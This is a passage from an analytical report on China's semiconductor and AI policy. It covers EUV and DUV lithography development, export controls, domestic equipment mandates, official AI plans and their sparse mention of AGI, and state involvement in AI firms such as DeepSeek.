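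The easing of 2026 did little to show whether Chinese chipmakers slow down when American chips return, because very few H200s had entered mainland China by that September. Huawei brought its next training chip forward that month, but it had hardly any new competition to respond to, so the move is weak evidence that Chinese chipmakers don't slow down.

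## Chinese lithography and chipmaking tools

Huawei's chips are behind Nvidia's largely because SMIC, which makes them, can't buy the best lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Chinese scientists have been building their own in a secret government project that insiders compare to the Manhattan Project. The project seems to date from about 2019, the year China lost access to ASML's EUV machines. Most American talk of a race to AGI came later, though the project does resemble the race that critics of such talk fear.

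### How a lithography machine works

Factories build a chip in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, they coat the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light strikes it. A lithography machine then projects a shrunken image of the layer's pattern onto the wafer from a master plate called a mask. A chemical developer washes away part of the photoresist, and other machines etch the uncovered areas or deposit new material there. The factory repeats these steps for dozens of layers, and each new pattern has to line up almost perfectly with the ones beneath it.

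The size of the finest detail a machine can print in one exposure is roughly proportional to the wavelength of its light divided by its numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light its optics can focus. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, a method called immersion, which raises the aperture to 1.35. This gives a ratio of 143 nanometres. A standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine uses light of 13.5 nanometres with an aperture of 0.33, a ratio of 41 nanometres, so it can print details about three and a half times finer.

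EUV light is very hard to produce and direct. An EUV machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning it into plasma at 200,000 degrees Celsius, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Commercial machines produce more than 600 watts of EUV light this way. Most materials absorb that light, including the glass of ordinary lenses, so the machine needs extremely precise mirrors, according to ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. The German company Zeiss takes months to make them. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips its customers made with EUV came out only in 2019.

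Chipmakers without EUV can partly make up for it with DUV machines through multiple patterning, which means splitting a complicated layer into several simpler patterns and printing them one after another. Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* quotes the lithography expert Chris Mack's rule of thumb that three DUV exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and four cost more. Each extra exposure also adds a chance of misalignment. Designers can leave more room for error, but that makes the chips larger, so fewer fit on a wafer.

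SMIC has taken the method further than many experts expected, and its newest process comes close to the 5-nanometre class. Industry insiders put the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. At the same chip size and wafer cost, halving the yield doubles the cost of each working chip. Mack doubts that 3- or 2-nanometre chips can ever make economic sense without EUV.

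### How China lost access to ASML's machines

Washington began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China. The later restrictions moved down to older equipment.

| Date | Restriction |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | The Dutch government cancels the licence to export an EUV machine to SMIC |
| December 2020 | SMIC goes on the Entity List, which cuts it off from American tools that only chips of 10 nanometres and below require |
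| October 2022 | The first broad American rule covers chipmaking tools as well as chips |
| 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for the NXT:2000i and later DUV immersion machines; in October Washington restricts some older models for certain advanced factories |
| January 2024 | A formal Dutch ban on sending two newer models to China takes effect |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands takes over from Washington the licensing of two older models |

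Gregory Allen, in a paper for CSIS, calls the cancelled EUV licence the start of the modern American approach to chipmaking tools. The ban of January 2024 applied to the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which cost €80 million to €90 million each, according to Dutch News' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024). The Dutch government had already withdrawn part of a licence for shipping them in 2023, which ASML said affected only a small number of Chinese customers (*Statement regarding partial revocation export license*, 2024).

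The September 2024 change in Dutch export rules was mostly administrative, though it looks like another loss for China. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) explains that the company would now apply to The Hague instead of Washington for licenses to ship the NXT:1970i and 1980i.

A much wider restriction was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The MATCH Act, which senators from both parties introduced in April, would cover most of the immersion machines that China can still buy. The Senate version gives American diplomats 150 days, or up to 240 with an extension, to persuade allies to adopt similar rules. If they fail, Washington can impose the restrictions on foreign companies itself (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). Congressional leaders have agreed to attach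 the bill to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. They also softened it so that ASML would need permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of being banned from doing so (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

Race framing may have played a larger part in this bill than in the 2019 decision. Its supporters say they want to stop China from making the chips that power AI, though the Senate text stresses AI's importance to military power. In July, Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

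ASML's finance chief, who has sales to protect, argues that the bill would speed up Chinese development of competing machines. According to Hindustan Times, this could happen if ASML could no longer maintain its machines in China and a Chinese lithography company hired ASML's local staff, took the machines apart and studied their data. The softer version of the bill makes this less likely, at least while Washington grants the permits.

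### Chinese lithography before 2019

China had been trying to make lithography machines for almost two decades when it lost access to EUV. In 2002 the science ministry began a project to build a DUV machine for 100-nanometre chips. Shanghai Electric Group founded Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) the same year, according to EqualOcean's *SMEE and China's Attempt to Replace ASML Tools*. One of the megaprojects in the 2006 plan then funded a 90-nanometre machine, and in 2017 the state started work on an immersion machine for chips of 28 nanometres and below.

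State research on EUV is nearly as old. An optics institute in Changchun built a simple demonstration rig in 2002, and in 2008 the chip manufacturing megaproject made EUV a research task. By 2015 Chinese institutes were working on mirrors, light sources, masks and photoresist, according to Wang's industry workshop talk, *EUVL Activities in China*. Their optics could expose an area of 0.5 by 0.3 millimetres, while a commercial machine exposes 26 by 33. A separate project on EUV photoresist passed its final review in May 2018. Its results included 15 patent applications and nine new PhDs, according to *化学所承担的国家科技重大专项(02专项)极紫外光刻胶项目顺利通过国家验收*, an announcement by the chemistry institute that led the project (中国科学院化学研究所). This was small-scale laboratory research, and nobody could have made chips with it.

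The 2015 roadmap was more ambitious, calling for a domestic immersion machine by about 2025 and an EUV machine by 2030. Chinese engineers were already describing their work as a response to foreign restrictions. China Services Info's *New machine raises country's image in photolithography*, a November 2018 report about a machine of a different design, says that developed countries had blocked China from importing cutting-edge lithography since the late 1990s. The complaint was exaggerated, because China could buy good machines that were a few years old, but it had nothing to do with AI.

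### Shanghai Micro Electronics and its successor

SMEE repeatedly failed to deliver its immersion machine. In June 2020 it said it would ship one for 28-nanometre chips in 2021 or 2022 (Zhang, 2020, *First China-made 28nm lithography machine expected to be delivered in 2021-2022*). It missed that date, and Tech Wire Asia's *China is anticipating its first 28nm lithography machine* gave a new one, the end of 2023. The most advanced product on SMEE's website that year was still a 90-nanometre machine without immersion, according to van Gerven's *Chinese chip gear maker readies 28nm-node immersion scanner*. In December 2023 a state-backed shareholder announced that SMEE had developed the 28-nanometre machine, then removed the claim from its post. The shareholder's stock rose by as much as 8% before the edit, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese Chip Gear Leader Achieves Key Breakthrough, Backer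 Says* (2023).

Chinese immersion machines finally went into production in the summer of 2026. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identifies the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company with no website. It has absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up affiliated with the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. Yuliangsheng began testing its own immersion prototype in 2025. Aishengna planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC and the memory chipmaker CXMT.

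These machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan noted that a factory needs a tool that stays accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers, which can't be established from a handful of early machines. But the machines would give Chinese chipmakers a fallback if the MATCH Act passes. They also arrived only about a year after the roadmap's deadline, so Chinese immersion lithography is fairly close to the schedule Beijing set before the dispute with Washington.

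Aishengna's history is more consistent with a response to the controls. Two state-owned shareholders set it up in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan of registered capital. The Netherlands was restricting advanced immersion machines that year, and the American rule on tools was ten months old. The entire chip manufacturing megaproject in the 2006 plan had a budget of 18 billion yuan, so 7 billion for a single lithography company is a lot of money, even allowing for inflation and for capital that the owners may not have paid in yet. Shanghai may also have concluded that SMEE needed replacing because it was failing, which it would have been with or without new controls.

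### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The government runs the project as part of a national chip strategy under Ding Xuexiang, a close associate of Xi Jinping who heads the Communist Party's science and technology commission. Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved, which employ thousands of engineers. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, briefs China's leaders on progress.

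Former ASML engineers, many of them Chinese-born and recently retired, built the machine by copying ASML's designs. They worked under false names, and one received an identity card in his alias along with his signing bonus. A separate group of about 100 recent graduates takes apart and reassembles lithography components while a camera films each desk. The project gets parts from old ASML machines and second-hand dealers, sometimes through intermediary companies that hide the buyer. It also uses restricted components from Nikon and Canon.

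The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor and is many times the size of ASML's machine, which is about as big as a school bus. It produces EUV light but had not made a working chip. Its main weakness is its optics, because the team has struggled to get mirrors as good as Zeiss's. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

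Most of this comes from two unnamed people, though others confirmed parts of it and Reuters also used patent filings and government documents. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, has since said openly that China is developing EUV equipment but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT.

The known progress since then is in light sources. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a start-up founded in 2024 by alumni of a Tsinghua University laboratory, exhibited one with an output of more than 15 watts, but didn't switch it on. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, the figure also seems to describe the light at the plasma, before any mirrors have collected it. In 2007 ASML's demonstration machines had about 10 watts after collection. In November a competitor, EUVIC Optics, raised about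 50 million yuan ($7 million), mainly from the Singaporean fund Vertex Ventures, according to iXBT. Its source can already help to inspect chips and develop photoresist, but it is far from a complete lithography machine.

Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. ANI's summary of his interview with The Korea Herald adds that experts doubt China can have a viable machine within ten years. Ahn's suspicion is plausible for announcements at a trade fair but not for the Shenzhen laboratory, because a government gains little bargaining power from a machine it is hiding.

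### What set off the EUV programme

Reuters calls the prototype the culmination of a six-year government initiative for chip self-sufficiency. That puts the start of the initiative in 2019, but doesn't establish when the Shenzhen project itself began. Two other dates support a start in 2019 or soon after. China began a big campaign in 2019 to recruit chip experts from abroad, with signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000), and Huawei recruiters were approaching ASML employees by 2020.

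In May 2019 Washington put Huawei on its Entity List, and in July the Dutch government cancelled SMIC's EUV licence. Both decisions limited what Chinese firms could buy, and either would have been reason enough to start developing chipmaking tools at home. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay and the congressional proposal for a Manhattan Project to acquire AGI came five years later. Chinese leaders had already heard vaguer American talk about rivalry in AI, but a Chinese planner did not need to believe any of it to see that SMIC would soon be unable to advance.

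China's earlier aim also explains part of the programme. China had been studying EUV for over a decade and already aimed to have a domestic machine by 2030, the date insiders now think realistic. But it was missing most of its equipment targets, and without a crash programme it would very probably have missed this one. Most plausibly, the losses of 2019 turned a minor research field into a national project. American controls caused much of this hardening, but race framing about AGI can't have caused the controls that came before it.

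Critics of race talk have given the project's secrecy too little attention. Rendall and colleagues doubted that China was racing to superintelligence partly because they did not see the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. The Shenzhen project has false names, isolated teams and a classified compound. But its purpose is different. One of the people involved said, "China wants the United States 100% kicked out of its supply chains." It would also be strange for a state that expected AGI to arrive by 2030 and decide who dominates the world to rely on a machine that might print its first chips that year.

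### Foreign tools in 2023 and 2024

China was buying more foreign tools than ever while it was trying to replace them. Chinese customers accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Allen also found that the three largest American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024.

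These purchases count against the view that Beijing had put self-reliance above everything else by 2023. Chinese factories were buying machines from ASML instead of SMEE, though SMEE had nothing comparable to sell. Allen suggests that the surge may even have slowed the growth of Chinese toolmakers for a time.

He interprets it mainly as stockpiling. Washington had promised to update its controls every year, so Chinese chipmakers had good reason to buy early. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and another toolmaker, ASM, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to put to use what they had bought and would probably buy less soon. Many machines had apparently not yet been installed. Some Chinese buyers were also asking suppliers to ship from outside the United States and to keep American citizens out of their supply chains, which suggests they feared further restrictions.

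But a chipmaker that was just expanding would have placed many of the same orders. China was building a lot of capacity for older chips and now makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips. New factories need tools well before they produce anything, so a company can own uninstalled machines without hoarding them. Allen himself thinks China would probably have expanded massively whatever Washington did.

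China's share of ASML's total sales fell to 29.1% in 2025, and the company expects about 20% in 2026. This fall doesn't show whether Chinese buyers had been stockpiling because they feared export controls. Stockpiling would lead to such a fall, because customers who buy early need less later, but so would the end of an ordinary building boom or more AI-related buying by ASML's customers elsewhere. The best evidence that the buyers feared controls is therefore their behaviour, especially their demands about American staff and shipping. That behaviour is weak evidence of how they regarded American talk of winning.

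### The rule on domestic tools

By late 2025, Chinese officials had told chipmakers that to get approval to build or expand a factory, they had to show that at least half its equipment would be Chinese. Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025) cites three people familiar with the matter, and no public document contains the rule. Officials usually reject applications that fall short, but they make allowances when Chinese tools are scarce and relax the requirement for advanced production lines. One source said officials would like the share to be much higher than 50% and eventually want factories to use only Chinese equipment.

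Chinese suppliers' share of the domestic market varies a lot by type of tool.

| Type of tool | Chinese suppliers' share in China | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Photoresist removal and cleaning | About 50% | 2025 |
| Etching and thin-film deposition | 40% | 2025 |
| Oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines | 60%, from the toolmaker Naura alone | 2025 or early 2026 |
| Immersion lithography | About five machines planned, against at least 340 DUV machines of all types in use | 2026 |
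| All tools | 35%, or a little over 25% | 2025, 2026 |

Sujai Shivakumar and two colleagues at CSIS say the Chinese-made share of chipmaking tools in China rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, beating the Made in China 2025 target of 30%. But that target applied to tools for 20- to 14-nanometre chips. Those tools are harder to make than most of what Chinese firms sell. Bernstein puts the share at under a tenth in 2021 and just over a quarter in 2026. A factory could meet the 50% rule with Chinese cleaning, etching and deposition tools and still use ASML machines for lithography.

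Xi did not ask for this kind of compulsion in 2016, and it goes further than the guidance on Nvidia's chips because the state can refuse to let a factory be built. It applies most strictly to older production lines, where Washington still allowed foreign suppliers to sell. Lost supply can't fully explain why the state forced companies to give up tools they could still buy. Officials may have expected Washington to restrict those tools next, and a few months later the MATCH Act made that expectation look reasonable. But they also acted as a government promoting an industry would, demanding Chinese tools where Chinese firms were already competitive and making exceptions elsewhere, much as they later did with the H200.

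### What accelerated after October 2022

Research budgets are the weakest evidence of an acceleration, because Allen found that spending by the large listed toolmakers was already growing very fast before the controls. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the first broad rule. Patent counts are also weak evidence. Naura filed 779 patents in 2025, more than double its total in 2020 or in 2021, but doubling over four or five years is growth of 15 to 19% a year. Naura's revenue rose 30% in the first half of 2025, and a company growing that fast would file more patents even without the controls.

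Huawei applied for a patent on EUV lithography in 2022, but it doesn't publish its spending on tools, so an increase in that spending can't be dated to that year's export controls. The big recruitment drive can't be dated to the controls either, because it began in 2019. Money for hiring was still available in March 2025, when the Changchun institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers.

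The clearest change was in what Chinese factories bought. A former Naura employee told Reuters that SMIC and others used to prefer American equipment and hardly gave Chinese firms a chance, until the 2023 restrictions left them no choice. Shivakumar and his colleagues likewise say that years of state support had achieved little before then because customers didn't want Chinese tools. Chinese tools then gained market share even as imports boomed, so their sales must have grown faster than imports.

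State-affiliated buyers placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, but lithography changed less than that number suggests. The orders were worth about 850 million yuan in total, little more than the price of one of ASML's advanced immersion machines. They averaged 2 million yuan ($290,000) each, so most of them must have been for parts.

Allen doubts that the controls sped up Chinese progress overall. He notes that China came to dominate solar-cell manufacturing equipment, which Washington never restricted, and that Naura is a leader in that field too. He also argues that no change in American policy would persuade Beijing to give up replacing foreign chip tools. He is probably right that the aim is fixed. But over 20 years a government can pursue the same aim much harder at some times than at others, and SMIC's purchasing department seems to have changed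 its mind only when American suppliers had to stop selling.

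## Official Chinese AI plans and the state's hold on AI companies

China's chip funds, purchasing orders and secret lithography laboratory are evidence of how hard it is trying to make its own hardware, but they reveal much less about what its leaders want the hardware for. The strong version of the warning, that American race framing draws China into a race to AGI, needs evidence about AI policy itself. That evidence comes from official texts and from how officials have treated computing power, money and the companies that build AI models. The main texts since 2020 contain very little about AGI. But since 2025 the state has taken a firmer hold on AI companies, which could be the start of a race.

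Official plans are an imperfect guide to Beijing's aims, since a government that meant to reach AGI first might not announce it. But provincial officials, state banks and company managers read the plans to find out what Beijing will support, and it would be hard to turn a whole country towards AGI without telling them.

### Xi on containment, March 2023

In March 2023, five months after the first broad American rule on chips, Xi told a group of business leaders that Western countries led by the United States were engaged in "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China, which he said had brought severe challenges to the country's development. According to Dawn, he also urged private companies to innovate more and become more self-reliant. Wong, Zhai and Areddy (2023) pointed out in *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech* that the rebuke was unusual because Xi had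 generally avoided criticizing the United States directly in public.

Xi was complaining about what Western governments had done. McDonald (2023), in *Xi accuses Biden of a ‘containment’ strategy that poses ‘unprecedented, severe challenges’*, wrote that Xi accused them of trying to isolate China and hold back its development, which could cover tariffs and alliances as well as chips. In the reported remarks, Xi did not mention American talk of winning at AI, and much of the public talk about AGI came a year or more later. The speech is therefore better evidence that export controls affected Chinese policy than that American talk did, although Xi had wanted self-reliance long before Washington controlled AI chips.

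### The Politburo session of April 2025

The Politburo, the two dozen or so leaders at the top of the Communist Party, held its second study session on AI in April 2025, after a first in 2018. According to the official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi wants China to "win superiority in the field of AI". He says it must face the areas where it is behind, and asks for a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software. The summary names neither the United States nor its export controls.

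Specialists who discussed the session in DigiChina's *Forum* disagreed about what prompted it. Paul Triolo saw Xi's remarks on chips as a direct response to American pressure. He thought Chinese leaders were worried about the controls and about an "increasing sense that the US intends to race towards AGI" and use the advantage against China. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little the message had changed from earlier years. Xinhua's summary doesn't mention large language models, let alone AGI or superintelligence, and the professor who lectured to the leaders works on computer vision and pattern recognition. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought that China saw itself as competing with the United States, but that it believed it could win by putting AI to use.

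If Triolo is right, this is the best evidence in any of the texts that American words reached China's leaders and influenced them. But he is inferring what they thought, and the summary does not mention American aims for AGI. Later that year he wrote that officials in Beijing had probably not thought through what the American story about AGI implied. Toner's observation is easier to check, and it holds up well.

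The passage on risk did change. Xi spoke of "unprecedented" risks and called for faster work on laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, wrote that Chinese leaders had not used that word about AI risks before, and that such summaries usually give safety a sentence or two instead of a whole paragraph. They noted that Xi didn't say which risks he meant. Still, leaders who had just decided to race for AGI would have had little reason to ask for more rules.

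### AI+ and its targets

The premier, Li Qiang, introduced the "AI+" label in March 2024, and the government published the full programme in August 2025, a month after the American AI Action Plan. The State Council (2025) wants the penetration of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The programme covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's welfare, government and international cooperation. Officials are to encourage the use of AI in crop breeding, care for the elderly, diagnosis and government paperwork. Universities are to consider giving students course credit for contributing to open-source projects.

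The State Council's reasons for the programme are almost entirely domestic. It expects AI to become a major source of growth, create jobs and improve public services. Chips are mentioned only as part of the support the programme needs, alongside data and skilled staff. The State Council does not blame foreign controls for anything or name a rival, and Transformer confirms that the programme does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

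The same article compares AI+ with Internet+, a 2015 programme to spread internet services through the economy, and cites a People's Daily article in which China's economic planning agency likened AI to the steam engine and electricity. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. He said AI+ is close to how Chinese leaders imagined the technology six years earlier. If he is right, Chinese leaders were emphasising the use of AI before the American chip rules and before most of the talk of AGI.

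### The Five-Year Plan and general AI

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China adopted in March 2026, has a more competitive tone. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute writes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that it mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the 2021 plan. ChatGPT came out between the two plans, so the number would have risen a great deal whatever Washington had said or done.

The tone of the new five-year plan is harder to dismiss. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, as translated by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, warns of protectionism, "hegemony and power politics" and a rivalry between major countries that is more intense than ever. It calls for China to gain the initiative in "fierce international competition" and for "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and several other fields. Triolo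 calls the plan sharper and more concerned with security than its predecessor, which officials drafted before the broad chip controls.

Chorzempa finds this language strikingly similar to that of the American AI Action Plan, which aims for unchallenged technological dominance. Chinese planners might have been answering the Americans, but Party documents have used military language about science for decades, and Xi was already comparing chips with the atomic bomb in 2018. The planners also give plenty of attention to problems at home. They write that demand is sluggish and far below supply, and that an ageing population will strain the economy. They present AI partly as a remedy for these problems.

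The plan's clause on AGI comes at the end of a sentence about encouraging AI agents, robots and other technologies. EUCLERA translates it as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The English version from Xinhua, the state news agency, is "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence" (*China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development*, 2026). Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, explains that the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI" and suggests a tool with many uses more than a humanlike mind. The government's work report for 2026, which sets priorities for a single year, does not mention AGI. Costigan concludes that officials consider AGI worth researching but not urgent.

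The plan's goals for brain research also include "a brain-inspired general intelligence system", so Costigan is not quite right that the clause is as close as the plan gets to AGI. This goal is a firmer commitment than exploring pathways. But it appears between work on brain diseases and a programme for new medicines, in a list that also includes nuclear fusion and polar exploration, which makes it look like a research project for neuroscientists rather than a national race.

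China's leaders were interested in general AI well before 2026. The official summary of a Politburo meeting in April 2023 told officials to take the development of general AI seriously and to guard against the risks. The meeting came more than a year before the most prominent American calls to race for AGI and five months after the release of ChatGPT, which is the more obvious cause of the interest.

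| Text | Foreign controls | American race talk | Domestic needs | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi's speech, March 2023 | Included in his complaint about "containment" | Not mentioned | Innovation by private companies | Not mentioned |
| Politburo session, April 2025 | Not named, but chips are a priority | Not mentioned | Industry, science, control of risks | Not mentioned |
| AI+, August 2025 | Not named | Not mentioned | Growth, jobs, public services | Not mentioned |
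| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Not named, but planners complain of protectionism | Not mentioned; general language about rivalry | Weak demand, ageing, new industries | A clause on exploring it and a brain research project |

The lack of any reference to American race talk is weak evidence that the talk had no effect. Chinese leaders seldom name the United States in such documents. The three later texts don't name the American export controls either, though Chinese leaders clearly had the controls in mind when they asked for chips. The texts do set out where officials and companies should put their effort, and AGI is a very small part of that.

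### Computing power

The Five-Year Plan calls for a national system to monitor and schedule computing power, and for lower costs for small and medium-sized companies. This is a form of national control, but a state racing to AGI would probably gather its best chips into a few enormous data centres and give them to the laboratories it trusted most.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China sees this as an attempt to reduce waste. Local governments had rushed to build data centres without considering demand or electricity enough, and many Chinese organisations still run their own machines. Only about 28% use cloud services, according to a state-backed think tank, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. A national network could send work to data centres with spare capacity. Schaefer attributes the emphasis on efficiency to the American chip controls, so this part of the plan supports the view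 that the controls affected Chinese policy. But the plan would spread computing power among more users, which is nearly the opposite of concentrating it for AGI.

The plan also promises feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which a laboratory could use to train very large models. Officials now have some control over who gets the best imported chips, since they decide which companies may bring in Nvidia's H200. A national scheduling system could give them more control. The government could later use these powers for an AGI project, but by the spring of 2026 Yi-Ling Liu had found no concerted move to centralise computing power.

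China might be hiding such a project, as it hid the lithography laboratory in Shenzhen. But an AGI project that followed the American approach would need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity. In 2026 Chinese companies were short of advanced chips, many of which Beijing was keeping out of the mainland. A smaller secret project, or one that uses a different method, is possible. Several prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think true AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world.

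### State money and private money

State investors have become much more active in Chinese AI. *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) cites PitchBook data showing that government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. Meanwhile, the total value of Chinese AI deals fell from $23.3 billion in 2021 to between $10 billion and $11 billion a year from 2024. State investors were therefore partly filling a gap in funding, which widened when Washington banned American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies from January 2025.

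The sums are small by American standards. The Chinese AI developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. According to Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*, OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May. Beijing could afford to give its laboratories far more than they have, and presumably would if it believed that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest.

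The Chinese state has spent more than $100 billion on data centres since 2021, which shows that it is interested in AI. But the money went to projects all over the country, and local officials chose many of them to meet their own targets, which led to the scattered capacity that Schaefer describes.

Beijing also influences companies through prices. Charles Sun of Yale writes in DigiChina's 2026 forum that the finance ministry has proposed that government buyers treat domestic products as 20% cheaper when comparing bids. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips because it wanted public contracts. In Sun's view, the state isn't telling companies which models to build. Ben Murphy of CSET adds that the Five-Year Plan would give leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach, even in state-funded research. A state rushing to reach AGI would be more likely to choose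 the approach itself.

### The DeepSeek round

DeepSeek is the most important test of how far the state's hold extends. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, openly wants to build AGI and had always refused outside investment until he began to raise money in spring 2026. On 6 May the Financial Times reported that the state-backed Big Fund was in talks to lead the round at a valuation of about $45 billion. Bloomberg Law's *China’s Chip Fund in Talks to Lead DeepSeek Funding, FT Says* (2026) added that the investors had not settled the details. Two days later The Information reported that Liang planned to put in the most money himself. Lazarus's article of 19 May nevertheless describes the Big Fund as the lead investor.

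Liang was the largest investor when the round closed in mid-June, contributing about 20 billion yuan ($3 billion) of the roughly 50 billion that DeepSeek raised. Jiang and Chen, in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*, say this contradicted the earlier talk about the Big Fund. The state instead invested about 1 billion yuan through the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. The table uses figures from a CIW newsletter, *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026).

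| Investor | Contribution, billion yuan | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | Keeps about 84% of control |
| Tencent | 10 | No vote; must hold for five years |
| CATL, a battery maker | 5 | No vote; must hold for five years |
| JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital | About 3 each | No vote; must hold for five years |
| National AI fund | About 1 | Votes; may sell at any time |

The May and June accounts are easier to reconcile because the two state funds are related. The AI fund was set up in January 2025 with 60.06 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). According to Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025), its money comes from the third phase of the Big Fund and a Shanghai investment firm. People who said in May that the chip fund wanted to lead the round may therefore have meant the AI fund, which the chip fund helped finance. Mint's *DeepSeek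 becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, a Wall Street Journal story, supports this. Its sources said the AI fund had at one point planned to lead the round and later reduced its investment to about $150 million. The May reports probably described a real plan that the fund later scaled back.

Adding the two funds together could overstate how much the state is spending. If the Shanghai firm manages the AI fund and contributed only a token sum, as managers of such funds often do, nearly all of the AI fund's 60 billion yuan came from the chip fund. That sum would be about 17% of the 344 billion yuan that the chip fund's shareholders had promised in 2024. Treating the funds as separate evidence that China has hardened its policy would then count the same money twice.

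*China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift* (Zhang, 2025) describes the AI fund as a move from supporting chips to supporting the whole AI industry. The industry and finance ministries set it up to invest in early-stage projects, according to *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (Cao). Spreading money among young companies is a more usual way to build an industry than to win a race to AGI. The fund's managers are willing to make exceptions, though, since DeepSeek was hardly an early-stage project by 2026.

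The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* reports that Beijing's AI fund was the only outside investor to invest directly and keep its voting rights, while the others had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. CIW concludes that anyone doing business with DeepSeek is now dealing with both Liang and Beijing.

But the AI fund supplied only about 2% of the money, and at DeepSeek's valuation its investment would buy roughly 0.3% of the company, so it can't outvote Liang. Chinese officials hardly need shares to influence a company anyway, as the Nvidia dispute showed. The fund's vote may be more useful for following what DeepSeek is doing, or as a sign that Liang accepts some state involvement.

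It isn't clear whether the state's part shrank because Beijing lost interest in leading the investment or because Liang insisted on keeping control. CIW says he raised the money because rivals were hiring away his researchers and he needed a formal valuation to offer his staff share options, so he could set terms. Either way, the government let a private founder keep control of the Chinese laboratory best known for pursuing AGI, which is hard to reconcile with a state-led race.

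### Limits on foreign capital and travel

Restrictions on AI companies give the state more practical control than its shares in DeepSeek do. In late April 2026 China's economic planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without permission. Lazarus attributes the instruction to Meta's $2 billion purchase in 2025 of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, which reportedly alarmed Beijing. Washington had already restricted American investment in Chinese AI more than a year before the instruction.

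The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the Chinese authorities were also telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive to use in negotiations, as many in China believe it did when Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief in 2018. Like much of the guidance on Nvidia's chips, this was apparently advice rather than a published ban.

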